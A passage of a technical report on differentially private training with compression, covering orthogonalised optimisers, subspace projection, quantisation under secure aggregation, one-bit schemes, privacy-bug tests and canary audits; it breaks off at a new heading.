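Here the weight matrix is m × n, and B is the batch size, which the rest of this report calls n. s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values of the noise-free gradient. The condition follows from Wedin's theorem, which bounds the angle between the true and noisy patterns by the noise's largest singular value divided by the gap s₁ − s₂.

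For example, one of the widest layers of ResNet-18 is 512 × 4,608, so √m + √n is about 90, and its measured gap was 0.27. At a batch size of 256, the noise multiplier was 0.88 and the condition requires a batch size of about 295, so the layer fails. At 512, the multiplier was 1.08 and the required batch size is about 360, so the layer passes. Wedin's bound gives no guarantee at the threshold itself, so reliable recovery requires a batch larger than the threshold.

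The next table gives the accuracy of WRN-16-4 at ε = 4.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | CIFAR-10, orthogonalised | CIFAR-100, DP-SGD | CIFAR-100, orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.4% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| 1,024 | 39.7% | 43.3% | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| 2,048 | 37.0% | 47.3% | 29.3% | 25.8% |
| 4,096 | 39.3% | 48.7% | 26.8% | 25.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of orthogonalisation grew with batch size. On CIFAR-100, where the gradients are much weaker, orthogonalisation raised accuracy only at a batch size of 8,192, from 21.6% to 25.8%, and lowered accuracy at every other size tested. The 25.8% was still below the best DP-SGD result, 29.3% at a batch size of 2,048.

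Orthogonalisation's largest gain was on WRN-28-10, which reached 54.9% on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 4,096, 20.9 points above DP-SGD's 34.0%, but that baseline was poor. DP-SGD's accuracy on this network fell from 44.1% to 34.0% as the batch grew from 512 to 4,096, probably because a fixed number of passes left it with too few steps. De and colleagues had reached 71.9% at the same ε with the smaller WRN-16-4 and ordinary DP-SGD. The ImageNet comparison is more convincing, since all optimisers used a batch of 32,768 and four altered copies of each image. Orthogonalisation scored 27.3% at ε = 8 and DP-SGD 24.6%.

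The condition also explains less than Shanmugam and colleagues suggest. They attribute the later crossover on WRN-16-4, compared with ResNet-18, to wider layers, but the widest layers of WRN-16-4 have 256 channels and those of ResNet-18 have 512. The gap s₁ − s₂ must therefore differ as well, and measuring it on private data uses some of the privacy budget. Dadsetan and Rudzicz's check is more practical because it compares the noisy singular values with the known noise limit, which uses none of the budget.

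#### Muon on images and text

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) tests Muon on images and text. It shows that clipping mostly shortens the average gradient and changes its direction only slightly. Muon's update doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so only the change in direction harms it. The paper's error bound still depends on d in the same way as DP-SGD's. The bound also assumes noise so weak that none of the paper's experiments with Muon satisfy the assumption.

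In those experiments Muon had the lowest average loss on CIFAR-10 at all but one batch size, though the differences at intermediate sizes were within the variation between runs. On a language model with 30 million parameters, Muon was best at small batches, DP-Adam was best near the batch size that gave the lowest loss, and a third optimiser, Scion, was best at very large batches. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern on images, where orthogonalisation helped only at large batches. Without privacy, Muon was best at every batch size. The results of Gaponov and colleagues therefore give little reason to choose Muon for private language modelling at the batch size that works best.

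### Signs of a stale or mismatched subspace

A subspace is mismatched if it never held much of the gradient's energy, and stale if the gradient has since moved out of it. Both problems show up mainly as accuracy that stops improving when the noise falls. Raising ε or enlarging the batch helps ordinary DP-SGD, but what the projection discards still limits a projected run. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, DP-SGD overtook the projected version for this reason.

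If accuracy rises with k even though more directions add more noise, the smaller subspace was probably missing useful signal. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.23, Zhou and colleagues got the best results with the largest k they tried, 50, and the slowest training with k = 10. Recomputing the directions every 10 or 20 steps instead of at every step lowered accuracy slightly but still beat DP-SGD, so on this task the subspace went out of date slowly.

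Projected DP-SGD releases noisy values for all d coordinates before it projects them, so one can estimate the share of energy the projection retains without further privacy loss, in the same way as for a fixed support. A share that is low from the start suggests a mismatch, and a share that declines during training suggests that the directions need refreshing more often.

Low-rank reparametrisation, LSG and DP-GRAPE add noise only to the short vector, so they release nothing about the part of the gradient that they discard. An occasional full DP-SGD step would release a noisy version of the whole gradient. It uses as much of the budget as any other step with the same noise multiplier, but it also trains the model. In gradient embedding, a poor match between the subspace and the gradients makes the residual longer, so the clipping threshold S₂ either removes more signal or must be raised,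 which adds more noise. Counting the contributors whose residual exceeds S₂ would detect this, but the count is itself private and needs its own noise.

Mismatch is especially likely early in training. Ito and colleagues found that freezing entries hurt accuracy for about the first five passes through the data, when the weights used to choose those entries were still close to random. Zhou and colleagues got better results on pictures of clothing when they trained normally at first and projected only from the 15th of 30 passes.

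When public data is used, the choice of dataset matters most. Zhou and colleagues drew their 100 public images from the same collection as the private ones, so their results represent a best case. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* proposes comparing candidate datasets by the distance between their gradient subspace and the private task's, which can rule out a poor match before private training starts.

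## Sending fewer bits per coordinate: quantisation

Sparsification and projection reduce the noise because fewer numbers need it. Quantisation sends all d numbers with fewer bits each, so the noise on the averaged update still has length σC√d/n. Cutting each coordinate from 32 bits to 16 would halve the 4 megabytes that a client in the running example uploads, but would not by itself improve accuracy. Quantisation matters to private learning because secure aggregation adds whole numbers, which means clients must round their updates. Clients can also round randomly, and this randomness can replace some of the noise they would otherwise add.

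### How rounding raises the sensitivity

Clients can quantise an update by rounding each entry to a multiple of a step γ. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring multiples at random, with probabilities that make the expected value equal the original entry. With γ = 0.01, an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.01 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Rounding to the nearest multiple would instead turn every entry smaller than γ/2 in magnitude into zero, and averaging over many clients would not recover those entries.

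Rounding after clipping can make an update longer than the clipping norm. An update of length 1 spread evenly over a million coordinates has entries of 0.001. After stochastic rounding with γ = 0.01, about 100,000 of them are 0.01 and the rest are zero, which makes a vector of length about 3.2. The noise then has to mask this longer vector.

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, limit the squared length of a rounded update to

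C² + γ²d/4 + √(2 ln(1/β)) · γ · (C + γ√d/2).

Stochastic rounding adds a variance of at most γ²/4 to each of the d coordinates, reached when a value lies halfway between two multiples of γ. The last term allows for random variation in the rounding. If a rounded update exceeds the limit, the client rounds the original again, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Kairouz and colleagues mostly used β of about 0.61. Repeating the rounding introduces a slight bias, which made no significant difference in their tests when clients had enough bits. Without the repeats, the noise would have to cover the worst-case length, C + γ√d.

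In the example, γ = 0.001 makes the second term 0.25, so the limit on the length rises from 1 to about 1.12 and the noise has to be about 1.12 times as large. With γ = 0.01, the second term is 25 and the noise has to be 5.1 times as large. Without the repeats, the noise would have to be 2 times as large for γ = 0.001 and 11 times as large for γ = 0.01.

The rounding errors do much less harm than the higher sensitivity. At γ = 0.01 they add at most 2.5% to the original noise energy, because the errors of 1,000 clients partly cancel. The higher sensitivity multiplies the noise energy by 26.

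### Wrap-around and random rotation

A smaller step reduces the rounding error but needs more bits, because the same total is then a larger number of steps. Secure aggregation works modulo a fixed number m, so each coordinate takes log₂ m bits, and the random masks prevent further compression. The server reads totals above m/2 as negative numbers. With 16 bits, m is 65,536, and the server would read a total of 40,000 steps as −25,536.

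The simplest way to prevent wrap-around is to give each client only 1/n of the range. With 1,000 clients, this uses up 10 of the 16 bits. Kairouz and colleagues instead allow the total to wrap, but make this rare by spreading every update evenly over the coordinates. Each client flips the signs of its entries according to a public random pattern, then multiplies the vector by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1/√d. The server reverses both steps after adding the updates. The client's two steps preserve the vector's length, so they do not affect the sensitivity, and they take only about d·log d operations.

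If all 1,000 clients in the example had their whole update in the same coordinate, the total there would be 1,000. After rotation, the typical total in every coordinate is about 1,000/√d = 1, similar to the noise. Walsh–Hadamard matrices exist only for sizes that are powers of two, so clients pad their updates with zeros. Padding adds 5% more coordinates in the example, but it added 68% for one of the paper's models, which has 5,000,500 parameters.

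Kairouz and colleagues choose γ so that the range covers k standard deviations of the total, with k between 2 and 4. A smaller k allows a finer step but causes more wrap-around. The table applies this rule to the example, using k = 3, and includes the extra noise that rounding requires but ignores the padding.

| Bits per coordinate | Upload per client | Step γ | Length of averaged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
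| 12 | 1.5 MB | 0.0030 | 1.82 |
| 14 | 1.75 MB | 0.00053 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2 MB | 0.00013 | 1.002 |

No step size works with 11 bits. A coarser step requires more noise, more noise requires a wider range, and covering a wider range with the same number of bits requires a coarser step. A workable step size exists only if m is larger than kσ√d, which is 3,000 here. The dimension therefore affects the number of bits as well as the noise, but its effect on the bits is mild, since quadrupling d adds one bit per coordinate.

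Experiments by Kairouz and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained three models, including a handwriting classifier with 1,018,174 parameters, almost the size of the example. With enough bits, all three matched training with continuous Gaussian noise. With 12 bits, training failed at every ε except 15 on the 5-million-parameter model, which predicts tags for Stack Overflow questions. After padding, √d is about 2,900 for this model, so by the rule with k = 3, training should fail whenever σ exceeds about 0.47, and σ can be that small only under a loose privacy budget. In a larger test with 1,000 clients per round and a 4-million-parameter model, 18 bits were enough to match the Gaussian baseline.

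### Noise in whole steps

Clients usually round their updates first and then add noise that is already a whole number of rounding steps. If they instead added ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounded, the server would receive a total of separately rounded messages. This total cannot be computed from the unrounded noisy total, so the rounding is not post-processing of that total, and the proof for Gaussian noise does not carry over directly.

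#### Binomial noise

In *cpSGD*, Agarwal, Yu and colleagues (2018) generate each client's noise by counting the heads in a series of coin flips and subtracting the expected number. The clients' flips together form one longer series, so the total noise also has a binomial distribution. To match the noise in the example with γ = 0.001, each client would flip 5,000 fair coins per coordinate.

The privacy guarantee has the same leading term as for Gaussian noise of equal variance, plus corrections that depend on the ℓ1 norm and the largest entry of a contribution. The corrections are small when the step is well below σC/√d. In the example σC/√d is 0.001, so a step of 0.001 is too coarse and 0.0001 would be better. An earlier analysis for a single number required about 78,000 flips for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the new one requires about 9,800. For ε around 1, Agarwal and colleagues match the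 privacy and error of Gaussian noise with about log₂(1 + d/n) bits per coordinate, plus a term that grows extremely slowly with nd/δ. The first term is 10 bits in the example.

Binomial noise has a maximum, which makes it less suitable for long training runs. If everyone else's total is zero and the noise cannot exceed 2,500, a result of 2,501 is possible only if the remaining person took part. Such results are rare enough for δ to cover in a single release. But as Kairouz and colleagues point out, they make the privacy loss infinite with non-zero probability, so the privacy accountants that give tight totals over thousands of training steps do not work with this noise. The bit count leaves out the effects of modular arithmetic.

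#### Discrete Gaussian noise

Kairouz and colleagues draw noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of the bell curve at that number. The noise is unbounded, and a single draw gives the same privacy bound as continuous Gaussian noise with the same σ and has slightly lower variance.

A sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so the proof must bound the difference, which is tiny when each client's noise spans several steps. For two draws, each with a variance of 3 squared steps, the logarithm of the ratio between the true and ideal probabilities is below 10⁻¹². In the example with γ = 0.001, each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of about 35 steps, so the correction is negligible. With a million clients per round and the same step, that standard deviation would be only about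 one step, and the bound would no longer give a useful guarantee. Up to constants, the error is the same as when a trusted server adds Gaussian noise. The table above gives the number of bits.

#### Skellam noise

Skellam noise removes the need for this correction. It is the difference between two independent draws from the same Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use it because a sum of Skellam draws is exactly a Skellam draw, however many clients contribute. Standard software includes Poisson samplers, but engineers would have to write their own discrete Gaussian sampler, and a naive one could break the privacy guarantee.

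The privacy loss with Skellam noise is at most 1 + O(1/μ) times that with Gaussian noise, where μ is the variance of the total noise in squared steps. With γ = 0.001 in the example, μ is about 1.25 million, and by this formula the excess is less than two parts in a million. Skellam noise has the same variance as the Gaussian noise it replaces, so the table again gives the number of bits. In tests on estimating averages, classifying handwriting and predicting text, Skellam noise matched the continuous Gaussian even under tight limits on bits and privacy.

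All of these mechanisms rely on every client adding its share of the noise. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%. Kairouz and colleagues found that privacy weakens gradually as more clients leave. The server can add the missing noise itself, which restores the protection against outsiders but not against the server.

The privacy noise can also come from the encryption. Capano and colleagues describe a form of secure aggregation, based on a problem called learning with errors, in which each client hides its update behind a mask that includes a small random error. Removing the masks from the total leaves the sum of these errors in it, and that sum can serve as the noise.

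### Counting the rounding as noise

In the mechanisms above, clients introduce error by rounding and then add noise. Alternatively, the randomness of the rounding can replace the added noise. Suppose each client in the example rotates its update, so that a typical entry is about 0.001, and then randomly rounds every entry to either +0.032 or −0.032, with probabilities that keep the average correct. An entry of 0.001 becomes +0.032 with probability 51.6%. The rounded value has a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.032, the same as the noise share each client would add under distributed differential privacy. The sum over 1,000 clients therefore has a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate, as in the original example, without any client adding noise.

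One person's data shifts this sum only slightly, and a sum of 1,000 nearly fair coin flips is close to a Gaussian, so to a first approximation the privacy loss is also the same. This approximation requires every entry to be well below 0.032 in size, which is why the rotation matters. If the analysis instead treated the rounded values as data to be hidden, the formula of Kairouz and colleagues with γ = 0.063 would require about 32 times as much noise, because it would not count the randomness of the rounding towards privacy.

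*The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (2022) develops this idea. Each client turns an entry into the bias of a coin, flips the coin a fixed number of times and sends the number of heads. The server sees the total number of heads, which follows a Poisson binomial distribution, and converts it into an estimate of the sum. In the one-flip version above, the total lies between 0 and 1,000, so each coordinate takes about 10 bits under secure aggregation and the total can never wrap around.

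The mechanism achieves the best possible trade-off between privacy and error, up to constants, and its estimates are unbiased. A smaller ε requires a noisier answer, which takes fewer flips and therefore fewer bits. With additive noise, a smaller ε requires more bits because it widens the range that the total has to fit into. The paper leaves tests on real federated datasets to later work.

### One bit per parameter

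Without secure aggregation, a one-bit message really takes one bit, but the server sees it. The privacy guarantee then has to be local.

Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, compare one-bit schemes for cars that jointly learn to choose routes. In the standard scheme, each client clips a parameter w to a public interval from c − r to c + r and computes

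a = r(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The client then sends one bit that stands for either c + a or c − a, with probabilities that make the expected value equal to w. The probability of sending the upper value is e^ε/(e^ε + 1) at one end of the interval and 1/(e^ε + 1) at the other, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly e^ε. At ε = 1, a is about 2.2r. The expected squared error of the average over n clients is at most a²/n per parameter.

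This is the lowest error for any unbiased one-bit scheme with two fixed output values and the same guarantee. Some other quantisers and randomised-sign methods become the same scheme at one bit, so comparing them as if they were different methods can be misleading.

Salehi and colleagues reduce the error by coordinating pairs of clients. One client in a pair uses a secret random number V between 0 and 1 to choose its bit, and the other uses 1 − V. Each bit still has the same distribution on its own, so each client's message keeps the same privacy guarantee. When both parameters are near the centre of the interval, one client usually sends the upper value and the other the lower one, so their errors cancel. Even when both parameters are at the same end, pairing lowers the squared error by about 37% at ε = 1.

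Pairing creates a privacy risk that this guarantee doesn't cover. A client knows its partner's random number, so if it also saw the partner's bit, it would learn on which side of a threshold the partner's parameter lies. The main guarantee also covers only one parameter at a time, and with a million parameters even a small ε for each could add up to a very large total. Salehi and colleagues therefore propose a version that mixes shared and independent randomness. It protects a client's whole upload, even if the server knows the pairs. At the same level of whole-upload protection, its error is 16.5% lower than that of independent rounding.

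In simulated traffic, pairing cut the average travel time by 14.3% compared with independent one-bit rounding at a per-parameter ε of 1. Both schemes send one bit, so this gain comes from the cancelling errors rather than compression. One-bit messages also made signed uploads 92.4% smaller than full-precision ones, which raised the average number of updates that reached the server and passed verification from 19.6 to 26.5 per round. Averaging more updates lowers the noise in the result.

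Pairing also made an attack more successful. At a per-parameter ε of 0.3, an attacker who watched 100 rounds of updates guessed a vehicle's starting road correctly 30% of the time with pairing and 22% with independent rounding. The attacker succeeded 91% of the time without privacy, and random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

#### More than two levels

Other mechanisms use more output levels. For example, the randomised quantisation of Youn and colleagues (2023) lets the designer set the number. More levels make the privacy proof harder, because every input must be able to produce every output.

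The quantiser proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (Nguyen, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) appears not to meet this requirement. It rounds each entry to the nearer of its two neighbouring levels with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise to the other. Its error stays bounded however small ε is, while the error of Laplace noise grows without limit as ε shrinks. In simulations, learning worked better with it than with a method that adds Laplace noise to rounded updates.

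However, the privacy condition applies only to pairs of inputs that lie between the same two levels. With three or more levels, an entry near the bottom of the range can never produce the top level, so an output at the top level rules that entry out. Even at ε = 0, the output reveals roughly where the entry lies. The bounded error therefore comes at least partly from weaker protection. With two levels, all inputs share one interval, so the condition covers every pair, but the total ε is still d times the ε for each coordinate. For a total of 1 over a million coordinates, the client would pick the nearer level with probability 0.50000025.

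### Rounding error with an exact Gaussian distribution

A client and server that share a random seed can give the rounding error any distribution. In the simplest version, subtractive dithering, both generate the same random offset V, drawn uniformly from an interval one rounding step wide. The client subtracts V from its entry and sends the nearest multiple of the step, and the server adds V back. The error is uniform over one step and does not depend on the entry. A Gaussian distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions of different widths, so if both sides also draw the same random step size from the right distribution, the error is exactly Gaussian.

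*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Ling, Shiu and colleagues, 2025) presents CEPAM, a federated training method that rounds several coordinates together, which compresses better than rounding them one by one. The client draws new offsets until the rounding error falls inside the required region. The same method can produce Laplace noise. Ling and colleagues argue that adding noise and then quantising is wasteful, because the rounding error makes the update less accurate without adding to the privacy guarantee. CEPAM uses the rounding error itself as the privacy noise.

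Quantisation could make messages very short. In the example, each client's error should have a standard deviation of 0.032, while the entries of its update are around 0.001. If the client rounded each coordinate separately, the steps would be about 0.1 wide on average, and about 99% of the values it sent would be zero. Standard data compression would reduce them to roughly a tenth of a bit per coordinate. The server generates almost all of the noise from the shared seed, so the client does not have to send it.

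The shared seed also means the method offers no protection from the server, which knows the offset and the step size and can determine each entry to within one step. Shiu and Ling (2026), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*, explicitly assume a trusted server, and the noise protects clients from each other and from anyone who sees the final model. Because each client shares a separate seed with the server, the server has to decode the messages one at a time, so the method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

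On handwritten digits, CEPAM with Gaussian noise was 0.6–2.0% more accurate than the baselines for a simple fully connected network and 0.4–1.0% more accurate for a convolutional one. Shiu and Ling applied it to gradients instead of model changes, proved that training converges, and reported gains of 0.8–1.1%. The gains probably come from avoiding extra rounding error, since the method still adds noise to every coordinate. Avoiding that error helps little unless the rounding is coarse. In the example, randomly rounding a noisy update with a step as large as the client's own noise would raise the noise energy by at most 25% and its length by at most 12%. This rounding takes about three bits per coordinate.

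## Checking the privacy claim and the measured gain

Anyone who reports a compressed training run claims that the stated ε is correct and that compression improved the model. A mistake in either claim rarely produces an error message. Code that adds too little noise still runs and produces a better model, so a surprisingly large gain can be a sign of a privacy fault.

### Choices that depend on the data

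Compression adds decisions that ordinary DP-SGD does not need, such as which coordinates to keep and when to refresh a stale subspace. The error to look for is a decision that depends on the raw gradients but is not counted in the privacy budget, such as choosing the top-k coordinates without adding noise.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that takes little compute. The developer runs the code on a small dataset and records the output of every function that adds noise. The developer then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset with the same random seed. During this second run, the test replaces each noisy output with the recorded one. Anything computed only from noisy outputs must now be identical in both runs, so a support that differs must depend on the raw data.

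The test also measures the distance between the inputs that each noise-adding function receives from the two datasets. In one example, the code doubles a count of records but declares a sensitivity of 1. With three records in one dataset and four in the other, the inputs are 6 and 8, so their distance of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity. The same comparison can detect an update that rounding has made longer than C.

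Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the datasets the developer tried. For example, it will not detect that a support was chosen from raw gradients unless the extra record is extreme enough to change that support.

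Some methods need to consult the private data. *Private Federated Learning with Autotuned Compression*, a 2023 paper, adjusts the compression rate by measuring compression error. Its algorithm reads the data twice in each round, once for a compressed sum and once for the error estimate, and the privacy accounting includes both.

### Error feedback

Compression that always favours some entries can stop training from converging. Error feedback counters this by saving what each round discards. *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020) gives the usual steps:

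1. Add the leftover from the previous round to the new gradient, scaled by the step size.
2. Compress the total and use the result to update the model.
3. Save the difference between the total and its compressed version as the new leftover.

The leftover contains private data from earlier rounds, which the privacy accounting omits. Suppose a model has two coordinates, with C = 1 and σ = 1. The server updates only coordinate 1 in round 1 and only coordinate 2 in round 2, and carries the discarded part of the sum forward without noise. One person's clipped gradient is (0.6, 0.8) in round 1 and (0, 1) in round 2.

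In round 1, this person shifts the released sum by 0.6, and the server saves the remaining 0.8. In round 2, the person shifts the sum by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, but the noise is scaled to a shift of 1. The mean privacy loss is the squared shift divided by 2, so the total for the two rounds is 0.18 + 1.62 = 1.8, while the accountant records at most 1. If sampling leaves the person out of round 2, their 0.8 still enters the sum, so the accountant's allowance for sampling is also wrong. A coordinate that the server skips for ten rounds could build up a leftover of 10 from one person.

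The replay test catches this fault because the inputs to the second noise-adding step are 1.8 apart. One way to fix it in federated learning is for each client to keep its own leftover and clip after adding it to the new update, so that it never sends more than C. Another is for the server to save leftovers only from noisy updates. This is post-processing, but the noise in the discarded coordinates returns in later rounds and cancels much of the benefit of compression.

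*Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiceSGD, which saves, in raw form, what clipping removes from the gradients. At each step, it clips this leftover to a separate threshold C₂, adds it to the average of the clipped gradients and then adds noise. It never releases the leftover. If training converges, the saved errors cancel the clipping bias, and the model stops where the true gradient is zero.

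DiceSGD needs more noise than DP-SGD by a constant factor. When Zhang, Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, DiceSGD reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for DP-SGD and 92.0% without privacy. They searched over three step sizes for both methods.

We would check the privacy proof closely before relying on it. Zhang, Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the standard analysis gives an extremely loose bound here, and their own analysis assumes bounded gradients, which DP-SGD does not require. Their proof covers clipping errors, so anyone who carries forward compression errors in the same way needs a new proof. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) develops a related method that adds momentum.

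### Tuning runs

Tuning runs on private data count towards ε even if nobody publishes them, because the choice of final settings depends on all of them. Ten runs, each with ε = 1, have a total ε between 3 and 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Compression adds settings to tune, such as k and the warm-up length, so it tends to need more tuning runs.

In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023) follow the common practice of leaving hyperparameter tuning out of ε. They acknowledge that in theory each run should count, and cite a method by Liu and Talwar for counting the search properly. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists.

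They also show how to tune with less computation. A run with a batch of 128 and σ of about 0.02 has the same noise on each averaged coordinate as one with a batch of 16,384 and σ = 2.5, at 1/128 of the computation. The small run provides almost no privacy, so this shortcut is suitable only for public data.

### Claims that compression adds privacy

Random choices made during compression protect people only from observers who cannot see those choices. Chen and colleagues, for example, keep the randomly chosen coordinates secret. If an observer sees more than the proof assumes, the stated ε is too low.

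*LoRA and Privacy* tests the idea that low-rank fine-tuning is private without added noise. In the variant it analyses, the released update is Y = GM, where G is the gradient matrix and M is a random symmetric matrix of low rank. An attacker who has two candidates for G can test them without knowing M by multiplying Y by the transpose of each. The product is always symmetric for the true gradient but generally not for the other.

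In 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10, an attack on noise-free LoRA detected almost perfectly whether a planted example was in the training data, with an AUC above 99.6% at every rank from 16 to 512. Earlier studies found that LoRA reduced such leaks, but they tested weaker attackers. If the algorithm also adds Gaussian noise, the random projection can make the privacy guarantee stronger than the noise alone would.

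### Audits with planted examples

An audit estimates how much a training run leaks. The auditor plants an unusual example, called a canary, in some runs and not in others, then tries to tell the runs apart. Under differential privacy, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If the auditor detects 50% of the canaries with 1% false alarms, ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. This is a lower bound because a better attack might detect more.

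Estimating these rates takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025). Newer audits use many canaries in one run and include each at random. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each canary a gradient that affects only one coordinate, and score the canary by adding up the noisy updates at that coordinate over the run. The scores of absent canaries form a bell curve around zero, and those of included canaries form a second curve centered on a higher value. They fit both curves, allow for sampling error, and compute the smallest ε consistent with the gap.

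They trained WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, which reduced accuracy by about one point. They then introduced three errors into code with a claimed ε of 8, and compared their audit with those of Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski and of Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

| Implementation | True ε | Steinke et al. | Mahloujifar et al. | Agrawal et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
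| Noise scaled to half the clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only when its result exceeds the claimed ε. The audit by Agrawal and colleagues caught all three errors, Mahloujifar's caught two and Steinke's none. Even the best of the three would probably miss an error that raised ε from 8 to 9, because it recovers only 72–86% of the true ε.

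Audits are weakest when the claimed ε is small. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tested four kinds of canary on the same network, and at ε = 1 all of them gave lower bounds on ε close to zero. The results varied widely between runs. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) derives conditions under which an audit from a single run cannot work.

A low audit result can also come from how the algorithm treats canaries. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) periodically remove the training examples with the highest outlier scores, such as those with the largest gradients. Each score depends only on the example and the current private model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours and the proven ε does not change. Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly, and audits of the filtered training gave lower bounds on ε near zero.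 Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered algorithm is more private or existing audits cannot detect its leaks.

Compression can also remove a canary from the update if the canary's coordinate lies outside the support, so the auditor has to plant canaries inside the support. Even then, an auditor who checks only the update's values will miss a leak through the choice of support.

Audits may also miss a mismatch between how the code samples data and how the proof assumes it does. Modi and colleagues note that researchers who train with shuffled batches commonly report the ε for independent random sampling. A privacy report should therefore state how the code sampled the data.

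### A fair comparison

The compressed and uncompressed runs should have the same ε, δ, definition of neighbouring datasets and unit of privacy. They should also have the same number of steps and batch size, unless the method is meant to save memory.

The uncompressed baseline needs its own search for the step size and clipping norm, as thorough as the one for the compressed run. Otherwise, gains from tuning can be mistaken for gains from compression. Sander and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 8. Better learning rates, parameter averaging and image augmentation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 36.1%, and a larger batch with fewer steps raised it to 39.2%. Most gains reported for compression are smaller than this 9-point improvement. Copying a baseline from another paper is also risky, since the 30.2% was their attempt to reproduce a published 32.4%.

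Several seeds are necessary because gains are often close to the variation between runs. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments by Sander and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 1 point. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.4. Zhang and Xie's learned mask beat a random one by 0.5 points at ε = 8, also with three runs each, so the gain could be chance. At that standard deviation, a half-point gap is twice its standard error only with about eight runs of each method. Runs on private data also use up privacy budget, so it is better to do them on a public benchmark.

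Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes, as when full DP-SGD missed almost all the diseased eyes in the EyePACS test. Compression can help or harm such a class. In the running example, a class with 1% of the contributors can add at most 0.01 to the length of the averaged update, and so 0.0001 to its squared length. A support chosen by energy will easily leave out coordinates that matter only for this class. We would report accuracy for each class and compare the learned support with a random one of the same size.

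### Other ways to lower the noise

#### Larger batches and more data

Sander and colleagues found that when σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on one signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = q√T / (√2·σ),

where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of steps. They call its inverse the total amount of noise, or TAN. The privacy budget is then roughly SNR² + 2·SNR·√ln(1/δ). Doubling the batch and taking a quarter of the steps leaves it unchanged.

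When σ is below 2, ε is higher than this formula predicts, because a person who is sampled stands out more clearly in that step. A formula by Bu and colleagues replaces 1/σ with √(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which is 31% larger at σ = 1 and 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. A training run with σ below 2 can therefore lower ε and keep v the same by doubling both the batch and σ, but this doubles the computation.

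More training data improves both privacy and accuracy, even without more computation. When Sander and colleagues doubled the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 images and kept the batch size, σ and number of steps the same, ε fell from 13.7 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.0%.

#### Correlated noise

The model at any step depends on the sum of all updates so far, so it helps if later noise cancels some of the earlier noise. Suppose training has two steps and each person takes part once. Ordinary DP-SGD adds independent noise z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, so the noise in the sum of both updates has variance 2. If the second step adds z₂ − z₁/2 instead, the noise in the sum is z₁/2 + z₂.

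An attacker can add half of the first released update to the second, which gives a version whose noise is independent of the first update's noise. A person whose data is used in step 1 then appears twice, at full and at half size, so the sensitivity rises to √1.25 and the noise has to grow by 12%. The variance of the sum is 1.25 × 1.25, about 1.56, still well below 2.

Matrix-factorisation methods, which Agrawal and colleagues also audit, do this for a whole run. DP-FTRL, the best-known early version, arranges the steps in a binary tree and adds noise to the total at each node. If there are 1,024 steps and each person appears once, the noise on any running sum has a standard deviation of at most about 10.5, compared with up to 32 for independent noise.

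DP-FTRL does not need random sampling, which suits phones that connect irregularly. But ordinary DP-SGD gains privacy from sampling, so DP-FTRL's advantage is smaller than in these figures when sampling is possible. Sensitivity also increases when the same person takes part many times.

#### Filtering over time

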